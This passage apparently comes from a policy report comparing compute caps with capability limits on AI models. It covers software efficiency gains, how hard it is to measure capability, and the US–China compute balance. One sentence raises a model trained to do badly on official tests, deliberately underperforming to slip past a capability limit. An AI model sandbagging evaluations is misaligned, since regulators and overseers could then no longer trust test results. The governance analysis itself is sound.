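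A capability limit addresses a weakness of compute limits, which allow more capability as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer held to the same amount of compute would have 27 times as much effective compute after three years. A compute cap would have to fall steadily to hold capability constant, and nobody can measure software progress well enough to set how fast it should fall.

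It is easier to count chips than to measure a model's abilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the official test. Petrie and colleagues, who discuss verifying test results with their sealed chips, call this a very difficult open problem.

The two kinds of limit would also affect the balance of power differently. A capability limit restricts how good each model is but not how many copies a country can run. If American and Chinese models both reached the same limit, the American lead in model quality would disappear, but the United States would still have roughly ten times as much compute as China to run its models.
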